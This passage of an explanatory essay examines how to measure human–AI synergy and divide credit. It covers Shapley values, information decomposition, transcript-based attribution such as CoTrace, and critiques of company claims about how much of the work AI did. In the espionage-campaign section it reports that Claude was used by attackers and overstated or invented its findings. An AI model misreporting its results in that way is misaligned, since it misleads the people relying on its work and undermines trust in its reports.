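People passed 17 of 90 attempts alone and 28 of 90 with the AI. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007, in a test that compares each person's results with and without the AI). Uplift and synergy are both about 12 percentage points because the human is the better member of the team. The AI almost never succeeded alone but still made people more successful, so a solo score near zero is a poor guide to what a system adds to a team.

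The pass rate rose most on the hardest tasks, from 6.7 to 23.3 per cent, though with 30 attempts in each condition that means seven passes instead of two. On the easiest tasks it rose from 36.7 to 43.3 per cent. The team's pass rate fell by almost half from the easiest tasks to the hardest, although Luo and colleagues describe its performance as stable across difficulty levels. Their conclusion that collaboration solves tasks neither member can solve alone is also too strong, because people alone passed nearly one attempt in five.

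Fifty-one per cent of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, such as another core algorithm. Luo and colleagues see this as a partnership in reasoning. It is at least a reason to doubt that the person always supplied the strategy and the AI only implemented it.

The results show that, for these people and this AI, there are tasks on which the team does better than either member alone by a clear margin. Luo and colleagues built and filtered the tasks to have that property, so the pass rates don't show how common such tasks are in ordinary programming.

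These figures also date from mid-2025. Luo and colleagues tested five models alone, choosing Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro from those available in Copilot's agent mode on 26 July 2025. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 3.11 per cent of tasks when allowed ten tries. The paper lists o3 and GPT-5 among the models left out and gives no scores for later ones. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so 0.67 per cent is a poor guide to what an AI could do alone on these tasks now. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a human depends on the model. If a newer model passed 40 per cent of the tasks alone, the team's 31 per cent would no longer count as synergy, and someone would have to test people with that model to find out whether they still added anything.

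## Dividing a joint result between the human and the machine

A team's score belongs to both members, but an employer setting pay, a teacher marking an assignment or a company advertising its product may want to divide it. In the 100-case example, that means crediting some of the 88 correct answers to the person and the rest to the AI. The rules for doing this start from the same scores, and each is reasonable for some purpose.

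### What the team loses without one member

The simplest rule is to remove one member and count the loss. In the example, the team loses 3 correct answers without the person, which equals its synergy, and 8 without the AI, which equals its uplift. Economists call such differences marginal contributions. These are last-member margins, because they measure what a member adds when everyone else is already present.

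The two margins add up to 11, which leaves 77 of the 88 correct answers unassigned. Seventy of these are cases that both members get right alone, so removing either one doesn't change the result. The other seven are unassigned because the margins also subtract the seven cases that one member gets right alone but the team gets wrong.

The rule gives absurd results when the overlap is large enough. If each member alone got the same 88 cases right, both margins would be zero, and the rule would credit neither member for any of the 88 correct answers. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out the same fault in teams of AI agents. When two agents supply equivalent information, each can compensate for the other's absence, so removing them one at a time underrates both.

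Last-member margins are still the right numbers for deciding whether to keep a member, whoever deserves credit for the rest.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that divides the whole score. It imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much the score rises when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. For member i of a team N, the Shapley value is

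φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, v(S) is the score of that group, and |S| is its size. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Two members can join in only two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

φ(human) = ½ [v(human) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(team) − v(AI)].

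If an empty team scores 0, the person gets ½ × 80 + ½ × 3 = 41.5 and the AI gets ½ × 85 + ½ × 8 = 46.5, which add up to 88. Each share equals that member's last-member margin (3 for the person, 8 for the AI) plus half of the unassigned 77.

The case for the formula, the Shapley value, is that it is the only rule that satisfies three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states formally in *Shapley value*. Efficiency means that the members who affect the score share all of it, so a member who never affects it gets nothing. Symmetry means that swapping members' labels only swaps their shares, so two members get equal shares if exchanging one for the other never changes the score. Linearity means that a member's share for two tasks combined is the sum of that member's shares for each.

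The axioms do not determine what an empty team scores. On yes-or-no questions, flipping a coin would get about 50 of the 100 cases right. If 50 is the baseline, only 38 correct answers remain to be divided, and the person gets ½ × 30 + ½ × 3 = 16.5 of them while the AI gets ½ × 35 + ½ × 8 = 21.5. If 80 of the 100 X-rays showed no fracture, answering "no fracture" every time would score 80, and using that as the baseline would reduce the person's share much further.

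| Rule | Human | AI | Total assigned | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-member margin | 3 | 8 | 11 | 27% |
| Shapley, empty team scores 0 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 88 | 47% |
| Shapley, empty team scores 50 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 38 | 43% |
| Shapley, empty team scores 80 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 19% |

In a two-member team, the gap between the members' Shapley values always equals the gap between their solo scores, which is 5 here. Raising the baseline shrinks the total but not the gap, so the weaker member's percentage falls.

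The baseline affects how much credit there is to divide. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, used a version of the Shapley value to find out which parts of a written set of instructions help an AI agent. On one set of mathematics problems, the agent scored 48.3 per cent with no instructions and 65.0 per cent with all of them, so only the 16.7-point gain should be credited to the instructions and divided among their parts.

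Because of linearity, it is possible to see where the person's 41.5 comes from, case by case (with an empty team scoring 0).

| Right alone | Team's decision | Cases | Human's credit per case | AI's credit per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | right | 70 | ½ | ½ |
| Human only | right | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Human only | wrong | 4 | ½ | −½ |
| AI only | right | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| AI only | wrong | 3 | −½ | ½ |
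| Neither | wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, where the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the person gains half a point per case and the AI loses half a point, although the person made the final decision. Each Shapley value here gives half its weight to the member's solo score, so members get credit for what they could have done alone as well as for what they did in the team. A person who copied the AI's answer every time would bring the team's score to 85 and still be credited with 40 of those correct answers, or 47 per cent.

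### A task that neither can do alone

Suppose instead that each member scores 0 alone and the team scores 100. This is a more extreme case than the programming tasks in CentaurEval, some of which people passed unaided. Removing either member lowers the score from 100 to 0, so each has a last-member margin of 100, and the margins add up to twice the team's score. The Shapley value gives each member 50, even if one member worked for a month and the other looked up one number. The result can't be divided in proportion to the solo scores, because both are 0.

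The equal split is defensible because the result depended completely on each member, and the four scores (nobody, human, AI, team) give no reason to credit one more than the other. Effort is a poor basis for dividing the credit, since it would reward a slow worker over a quick one. Someone who believes that a member's contribution is how much the result depended on them should accept 50 each.

A stronger objection is that one member may have been easy to replace. If a second person could have done the human part equally well, the Shapley value can include that person as a third member. The result then requires the AI but only one of the two people, so the AI's share rises to two thirds and each person gets one sixth. With nine interchangeable people, the AI gets 90 per cent.

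The shares also depend on the number of AI members. If engineers split the AI into one agent that searches and another that writes, and the task needs both agents and the person, each gets a third. The person's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent, although their work has not changed. The equal split follows correctly from describing the team as two members with no substitutes, but it does not show who did what. Claiming on this basis that the AI did "half the work" would mislead most readers.

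### The score of a person working alone

All of these calculations require scores for teams with a member missing. In the 100-case example, each member judged every case alone. In ordinary work, people don't usually write the same report both with and without the AI, so someone has to run a separate comparison or estimate the missing score.

The person's solo score is hard to estimate, because people work differently when the AI is absent. A programmer without an assistant might take longer, ask a colleague, reuse old code or attempt a simpler design. A radiologist who knows that the AI's answer will follow may take less care over the first judgement than one who works alone. Each of these ways of working gives a different score, and it isn't obvious which score the formula should use.

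The choice can change the result even when the team's work stays the same. In the earlier example, the person's solo score falls from 80 to 72 after a year with the AI, while the team still scores 88. If an empty team scores 0, the person's Shapley value falls from 41.5 to 37.5 and the AI's rises from 46.5 to 50.5. The AI gets more credit because the person has lost skill, possibly from using the AI.

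The timing of the AI's removal also affects the result. Li and colleagues found a similar difficulty in written instructions, where deleting one part could leave another referring to something that no longer existed. The score then fell more because the instructions were broken than because the deleted part was valuable. The same problem would arise if a programmer left all the testing to an AI assistant and then lost it halfway through a project. In a fairer comparison, the programmer would know about the removal from the start.

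An experiment that randomly gives the AI to some people but not others avoids much of this trouble, provided the people without it can work as they normally would. But it estimates an average for the group, so it can't show how well a particular person would have written a particular report.

### Information that neither member has alone

Another approach starts from what the members know rather than their scores. In October 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* argued that researchers use "synergy" to mean several things and so cannot properly compare or dispute one another's claims. It proposed basing such claims on partial information decomposition, a method that divides up the information two sources carry about a third variable.

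The unit is the bit. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The method divides the total into redundant information, which either member could supply, information unique to the human, information unique to the AI, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. Writing I for information about the right answer, the three equations are

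I(human) = redundant + unique to human

I(AI) = redundant + unique to AI

I(both) = redundant + unique to human + unique to AI + synergistic.

This example isolates the synergistic part. A person sees an X-ray of a patient's left wrist, and an AI sees one of the right. Each wrist has a 50% chance of being broken, independently of the other, and they must determine whether exactly one is broken. Logicians call this relation XOR, for "exclusive or".

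| Left wrist (human) | Right wrist (AI) | Exactly one broken? |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | no |
| broken | intact | yes |
| intact | broken | yes |
| broken | broken | no |

Someone who knows only that the left wrist is broken still has an even chance of guessing the answer. The person and the AI each have 0 bits alone, but together they have 1. Since none of the parts can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergistic. If the question were about the left wrist alone, the bit would be unique to the person if only the person saw that wrist, and redundant if the AI saw it too.

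The Shapley value would split the XOR bit equally. Information decomposition leaves it undivided, which describes the situation better but doesn't help anyone who needs a percentage for each member.

A more serious difficulty is that there are three equations and four unknowns. Someone has to define redundancy before the other parts have values, and researchers have proposed many competing definitions. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(human) and I(AI). Suppose the team must now report on both wrists, which takes two bits, and the person supplies one bit and the AI supplies the other. The natural description is one unique bit each and no synergy. But I(human) and I(AI) are both one bit, so the common definition finds one redundant bit, no unique information and one bit of synergy, even though the two wrists are unrelated. On this task, whether the team counts as synergistic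 depends on the definition of redundancy.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* acknowledges that unrelated sources can count as redundant under this definition, and that some of the requirements behind the rival definitions contradict each other. It recommends choosing a definition that suits the problem and checking whether others give the same result. They do in the XOR example, because a member that provides no information on its own has none in common with the other member.

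Different definitions of synergy can give different amounts in the 100-case example. Suppose half of the X-rays show fractures, and the pattern of right and wrong answers is the same for fractured and intact bones. The person's answers then carry 0.28 bits of information about whether the bone is fractured, the AI's carry 0.39, and the two together carry 0.49. The common definition gives 0.10 bits of synergy, but the equations also allow any smaller amount, down to zero.

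Even the 0.10 bits would not make the team more accurate. When the two members disagree, the AI is right in 15 cases out of 25, so the best way to combine their yes-or-no answers is to follow the AI, which scores 85. The person's answer shows how much to trust the AI's, which is right 93 per cent of the time when they agree and 60 per cent when they don't, but it never justifies overruling the AI. To reach 88, the person has to use something beyond these answers, such as a second look at the image. Evidence of synergistic information is therefore not evidence of synergy in the sense of a better score, or vice versa.

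The same paper applies its framework to Riedl and Weidmann's experiment by process of elimination. It assumes that the AI's own information is close to zero on problems the AI could not solve alone, and finds that people still did better on these problems with the AI than without it (estimate 0.80, interval 0.59 to 1.01). On hard problems, where people alone also know little, it concludes that the remaining gain must be almost entirely synergistic.

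This makes simple copying of right answers an unlikely explanation for the gain on those problems. It is weaker as a measure of synergy, because an AI that gets the final answer wrong may still provide useful information, such as a correct first step. The paper also defines synergy to include cases where the AI prompts people to use knowledge they already had. That may be a sensible convention for information theory, but if a tutor says "think again" and the student then finds the answer, the student would probably claim most of the credit.

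### Reading credit from the record of the work

Neither solo scores nor information measures account for how the members produced the result. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) tried to assign credit from the transcript of the work instead. Their system, CoTrace, released in May 2026, focuses on who decided what the result should be. For example, a student may type every word of an essay whose thesis came from an AI, and a detector that uses only the finished text could not identify where the thesis came from.

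CoTrace uses language models to analyse a conversation in four steps. It first breaks each message into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. Next, it identifies the outcomes the conversation is meant to produce, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan. It then splits each outcome into requirements that a reader could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". Finally, it records who created, revised or deleted each requirement, and when.

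The third step compares each requirement with earlier messages and labels their influence on it as direct or indirect. A message has direct influence if it states or changes the requirement, and indirect influence if it provides something that led to the requirement, such as a question or a draft. Each link between a message and a requirement gets a score from 1 to 5. The last step adds up the scores for each speaker, keeping shaping and execution separate.

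For example, an AI asks whether the afternoon should be slower, and the user replies that there must be a rest stop after lunch. The user's request scores 5, and the AI's question might score 2 for indirect influence. The user would get 5/7, or 71 per cent, of the shaping credit for that requirement, and the AI would get 29 per cent. If credit went only to whoever stated the requirement, the user would get all of it.

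Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. Its role grew as the goals became more specific. When they counted only who created each requirement, the AI's share was 33 per cent in academic writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis. Someone could play the AI's part down or up by choosing among these figures.

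The shares also depend on how people use the AI. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the AI's share of requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent when the users, played by language models, were encouraged to leave their requests vague. The number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result, so a larger share of the requirements is not a sign of better work.

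Ten people then planned trips with an AI and rated each side's contribution before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Their average rating of their own part in the execution fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their average ratings for goal-shaping changed much less, rising by 0.2 for themselves and falling by 0.4 for the AI. Kim and colleagues conclude that people had misjudged their contributions. They acknowledge that people may also have moved their ratings towards whatever numbers the tool showed them. The study did not test this by showing another group a deliberately inaccurate analysis.

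One participant objected that CoTrace had given them no credit for execution, although they had used the AI's suggestions as a template and chosen among them. They said the tool "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Transcripts in general contain what people typed, but not the options they silently rejected, what they checked elsewhere, or whether they would have thought of the AI's suggestion anyway. A radiologist who studies an image for ten minutes and then agrees with the AI leaves the same record as one who agrees at once.

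The analysis also depends on the model that performs it. When Kim and colleagues replaced their usual judge, GPT-5.2, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requirements traced to the AI rose from 37 to 77 per cent. Larger models agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely. One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and judged more than 90 per cent of the items correct, but this kind of check can't find requirements that the system missed.

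Even an accurate trace of a collaboration would not determine how much credit to give. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review how students had worked with an AI on an assignment. They identified broadly similar patterns of use, but one lowered a student's mark from 100 to 0 and the other left it at 100.

### Why methods for AI teams do not transfer easily

Engineers who train teams of language-model agents need to know which agents to reward, and they can run tests on an agent that they could not run on a person. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a system in which a planner divides up a question and workers use tools to answer the parts. Because the paper treats the full Shapley calculation as intractable, its method masks one worker's part of a finished run and checks whether the final answer is still right. This measures a last-member margin,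 the difference a worker makes when added to all the others, although the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value. Two workers who find the same fact may therefore both get no credit. The planner's credit is a scaled average of the workers' positive credits, and the paper does not test what happens without the planner.

The method may still be good enough for training, because a training signal only has to push the agents in a useful direction, whereas a division of pay or authorship has to be fair to each member. The method averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, against 30.8 for the best alternative, although it also changed other parts of the reward.

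Jiang and colleagues use a language model to trace each scored part of an answer back through a single run, then apply the Shapley formula to the agents whose work that part relied on. If one agent found the key evidence and another wrote the answer from it, each gets half the credit. An agent that only reworded the evidence along the way gets none. This method avoids rerunning the team with an agent removed, which is expensive and changes everything the later agents read.

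They tested this on 50 medical questions with three agents, for which the exact Shapley calculation needs scores from seven different groups of agents. The single-run method used 85.7 per cent fewer model calls. Its ranking of the agents had an agreement score of 0.81 with the exact ranking, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. The agents worked separately and did not build on each other's answers, which is the easiest case. An agent's credit for a success is a poor guide to the damage it could do, because in more complicated teams some agents contributed little content but could still make the whole system fail when the researchers corrupted their output.

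When one member is a person, the number of groups to score is a problem only in larger teams. A person and one AI need just four scores, but a person and five AI agents form 64 possible groups, 32 of which include the person. Repeated attempts are a problem in a team of any size. Li and colleagues calculate that a straightforward valuation of 50 instructions would take 40,800 runs. Engineers can run an agent thousands of times from the same starting point, but a person remembers the case after the first attempt, learns from it, and gets tired. Using a new person for each attempt avoids this, but it measures what people contribute in general rather than what this person contributed.

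Masking is no easier, because deleting a person's messages from a transcript leaves the AI's replies to them and whatever the person had already persuaded it to do. Tracing a single run requires no deletion, but each member's reasoning must be in the text. Agents that communicate only through messages nearly meet this condition, but a doctor who changes a diagnosis after noticing a faint line on an X-ray may type only the new answer.

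## Claims about how much of the work AI did

Few public claims about AI's share of joint work use a formal rule for dividing credit. Most give a percentage of something easier to count, such as tasks or lines of code. The meaning of that percentage depends on the unit, who judged it, what the people contributed, and how the work would have gone without one of the team's members.

### Tasks that Claude "leads"

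On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At the lowest level, AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured. It put more than 90 per cent of the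 work at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3.

"Leads" overstates the AI's role at AL4. Someone who leads a project usually chooses its aim, but at AL4 a person does that in the prompt. The 26 per cent is the share of the work in which Claude did most of the execution with little direction. It does not measure how much of the company's progress depended on Claude, or how much work would continue without the staff.

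The size of the rise also depends partly on the cut-off between levels. Suppose a researcher used to send ten messages directing Claude during a task and now sends two. Claude may be doing only slightly more of the work, but the task moves from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below the cut-off in February, a modest improvement in the model could move a large share of them above it.

Anthropic had its own models do the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The choice of rater can matter a great deal. In CoTrace, changing the judge doubled the share attributed to the AI.

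If the same raters scored both months, being always a little too generous could not explain the whole rise. They rated under 1 per cent of February's work AL4, so they can't have wrongly given that rating to more than 1 per cent of the work that month. But by August many more tasks may have been close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where a generous rater would make most of its mistakes. Staff who had not seen Claude's ratings could check this by rating a sample of the same tasks.

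### Lines of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the percentage of lines engineers added to the production codebase that company records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because those records have gaps and some of the lines not attributed to Claude are auto-generated. Its leaders had earlier given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which included scripts and experimental code. Engineers directed and reviewed Claude's work.

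The total amount of merged code has grown, so Claude's 80 per cent share does not mean that it now does 80 per cent of what engineers used to do. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 20 per cent of that did not come from Claude, that portion alone is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. If Claude's true share was 90 per cent, the remainder is 0.8 times the 2024 output. In both cases, most of Claude's code is additional to what people were merging before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

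Staff estimates come closer to measuring uplift. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. If that is right, three quarters of their output depended on Claude. But if nothing would have been produced without the staff, all of the output also depended on them, so their share of the credit is not just the remaining quarter.

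Using an AI for a piece of work is also different from depending on it. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, staff reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive. A 50 per cent gain raises output from 1 to 1.5, so only a third of the total depended on Claude.

All these figures rely on people's guesses about how they would have worked without the AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey in May and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

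### From faster staff to faster progress

Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June publication did not separate the effect of AI's help from the effects of more computing power, more data and human-led research. METR tried to separate them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

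METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in speed. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1, then it accounts for 40 per cent of the present pace. The same calculation gives 18 and 53 per cent at the ends of METR's range. These figures exclude the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

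Even this estimate is mostly about people working with AI. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly through AI assistance and less through fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that the autonomous contributions would soon grow. The estimate therefore compares a company that uses AI heavily with the same company using less of it.

The staff reported far larger gains. Those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, and noted that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

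Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could shrink to a doubling overall. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

With s = 12 and p = 0.55, the total speed-up is 2.0, because the remaining 45 per cent of the work takes as long as before. Anthropic has already encountered one such bottleneck in human code review.

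Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would risk handing other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

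### More activity than output

Outside the AI companies, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. MIT Sloan reported these findings in September 2026.

These results can give two very different shares for AI's contribution. Where activity rose by 180 per cent, from 1 to 2.8, AI accounts for 64 per cent of it (1.8/2.8). Releases rose from 1 to 1.3, so AI accounts for 23 per cent of them (0.3/1.3). The first figure is a maximum, so the average gap would be somewhat smaller, but a company that reports only activity will still make its AI look more important than one that reports finished products. Downloads did not rise, which also counts against the idea that programmers were putting the extra effort into fewer, better releases.

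Two case studies show the same gap when the work is research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they had worked on rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

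The agents' share of the engineering, measured by activity, was 100 per cent, but none of their results were accepted. The original researchers were well placed to notice mistakes, although they may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering on a research project without producing research that experts accept.

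### Tasks that succeeded with human help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains more about what people did than most company claims do. OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers gave to agents by how long each would probably have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success and difficulty, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

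These tasks can't simply be added to the agents' record. Suppose that 60 out of 100 such tasks succeed, 33 of them with an intervention. The agents finished the other 27 after receiving only the request. They might have finished all of the 33 alone, or none. Assuming that no intervention spoiled a task that would have succeeded, their success rate without help is between 27 and 60 per cent.

The word "involved" doesn't specify whether the interventions were necessary. A person might have rescued the task by telling the agent that it had misunderstood the problem, or only told it to carry on, which may have changed nothing. OpenAI could find out which interventions were necessary by restarting an agent from its state just before the first one and letting it finish alone.

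OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. Agents therefore accounted for 76 per cent of the combined hours (3.1/4.1), but an hour of running time may produce a finished experiment or a failed one. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced, but a small amount of planning can determine how all the other hours are used.

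### The enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The two accounts are compatible, because Claude could have "helped" even if people did much of the work. The dispute is about whether AI made the discovery or completed the last step of one made by humans.

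Choosing the question and supplying unpublished findings should count as contributions if the result depended on them. Choosing a question can count for little when anyone in the field could have asked it, but this group had apparently identified a system worth years of study and gathered evidence about it that Claude could not have found in the published literature. If Claude would have got nowhere without this, the whole discovery depended on the group.

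The same test applies to Claude. If the group would never have found the answer without Claude, removing Claude also removes the whole discovery, and the Shapley value gives the group and Claude half the credit each. If the group would have found it a month later, Claude's contribution was to bring the discovery forward by a month. If any of three companies' models could have done Claude's part, the group's Shapley value rises from 50 to 75 per cent, because the group was harder to replace than any one model.

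Nobody has shown which of these is true. Researchers could give the same model only the published literature and see whether it reaches the same result. They could also give the group's findings to an expert who has not worked on the problem. If the expert quickly sees the answer, most of the difficulty was in obtaining the findings.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people needed for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. People also chose the targets.

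The estimate measures tactical work, so it does not mean that Claude was responsible for 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's success. The few decisions people made may have mattered more than all the steps in between. Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers would have had to check its results.

Anthropic made the estimate itself, and it could see what Claude did much better than what the attackers did elsewhere. Suppose it recorded 90 actions by Claude and 10 by people. If the people also took 100 actions that Anthropic could not see, Claude's true share would be 45 per cent rather than 90.

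Ars Technica reported that outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the attack had been. Some critics complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check, and some compared Claude's role with that of older attack software. Ordinary software has long carried out many of the steps in such operations, so it is not remarkable in itself that Claude carried out a high share of them. To judge what Claude added, we would also need to know what the same people could have achieved with the older software. The attackers would be no less responsible whatever the answer.

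### What the AI can do and what the team did

A claim that an AI can do something needs evidence from tests in which people's help is fixed in advance and every attempt counts. In one such test, of a narrow task, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. People set the goal and the checks once, for all the models.

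A research project that Anthropic published in April 2026 supports a broader claim, with more qualifications. Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, so the result is evidence that Claude can design experiments when people have chosen the problem and a way to score it. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

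Another of Anthropic's tests shows how easily a comparison can overstate the AI's ability. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held in ordinary work, researchers would have to be off course at more than two thirds of moments for the model's suggestions to be preferred more often than theirs.

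The other claims mostly describe what a team did.

| Claim | What it supports | Comparison that would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D | Team did this | The same kinds of task without Claude |
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Team did this | Similar engineers without Claude, judged on working features |
| Agents succeeded at 4–8 hour tasks | AI can do those it finished without intervention; team did the rest | A restart from just before the first intervention |
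| Agents did all the engineering in two research projects | AI can do the engineering, but not yet research that the experts accepted | More projects and additional judges |
| Claude helped discover an enzyme system | Team did this | Claude without the group's findings, and the group without Claude |
| AI did 80–90% of an espionage campaign's tactical work | Team did this | The same people with older software |

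Much of the missing information is easy to record during the work. A useful record would include who chose the problem, what material the AI started with, what each intervention changed, how many attempts failed, and who judged the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies also track measures such as how researchers divide their time. This would help show whether people are doing less of the work or have moved to other parts of it.

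Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, proposes recording the role that AI played, distinguishing language editing from recommending a decision, for example, and identifying the decisions that a named person must be able to explain and defend. A record of where a judgement came from can't establish that anyone has taken responsibility for it. A peer reviewer may submit the same AI-written criticism after checking it carefully or without understanding it.

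Records are also reliable only if people keep them honestly. Ye describes interviews with journalists in Chinese newsrooms who used AI widely but were reluctant to tell colleagues in case they seemed lazy. Workers are therefore likely to understate how much of the work AI did, while companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive and are likely to overstate it.

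## Group ability and responsibility in formal models

So far, capability has meant a team's success rate. Logicians who study multi-agent systems are stricter and say a team can achieve a result only if its members have a joint plan that guarantees it whatever anyone else does. Other researchers have used similar models to work out who is responsible when a team fails.

### What a group can guarantee

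The simplest of these systems is coalition logic, which Pauly (1999) proposed in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*. A coalition is any group of agents, from a single agent to all of them. At each step every agent picks an action, and their combined actions determine what happens next. A coalition is effective for a result if its members can pick actions that produce it no matter what the other agents do.

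Suppose an AI agent prepares an update to a company's software and a human approver decides whether to publish it. To keep the model small, assume that a fully tested update is always safe and an untested one never is.

| | Human approves | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI submits a tested update | safe release | no release |
| AI submits an untested update | unsafe release | no release |

Neither the human nor the AI can guarantee a safe release alone, because the AI may submit an untested update and the human may reject a tested one. Together they can guarantee one if the AI tests the update and the human approves it. Each can alone guarantee the weaker outcome that no unsafe release happens, the human by rejecting every update and the AI by always testing.

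Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, extends this idea to plans with many steps. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) set it out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. A typical formula is

⟨⟨human, AI⟩⟩ F safe release.

In words, the human and the AI have a joint strategy that ensures a safe release eventually happens, whatever anyone else does. A strategy is a plan that gives each member an action for every state that could arise. F stands for "eventually", and other symbols stand for "at the next step", "always" and "until".

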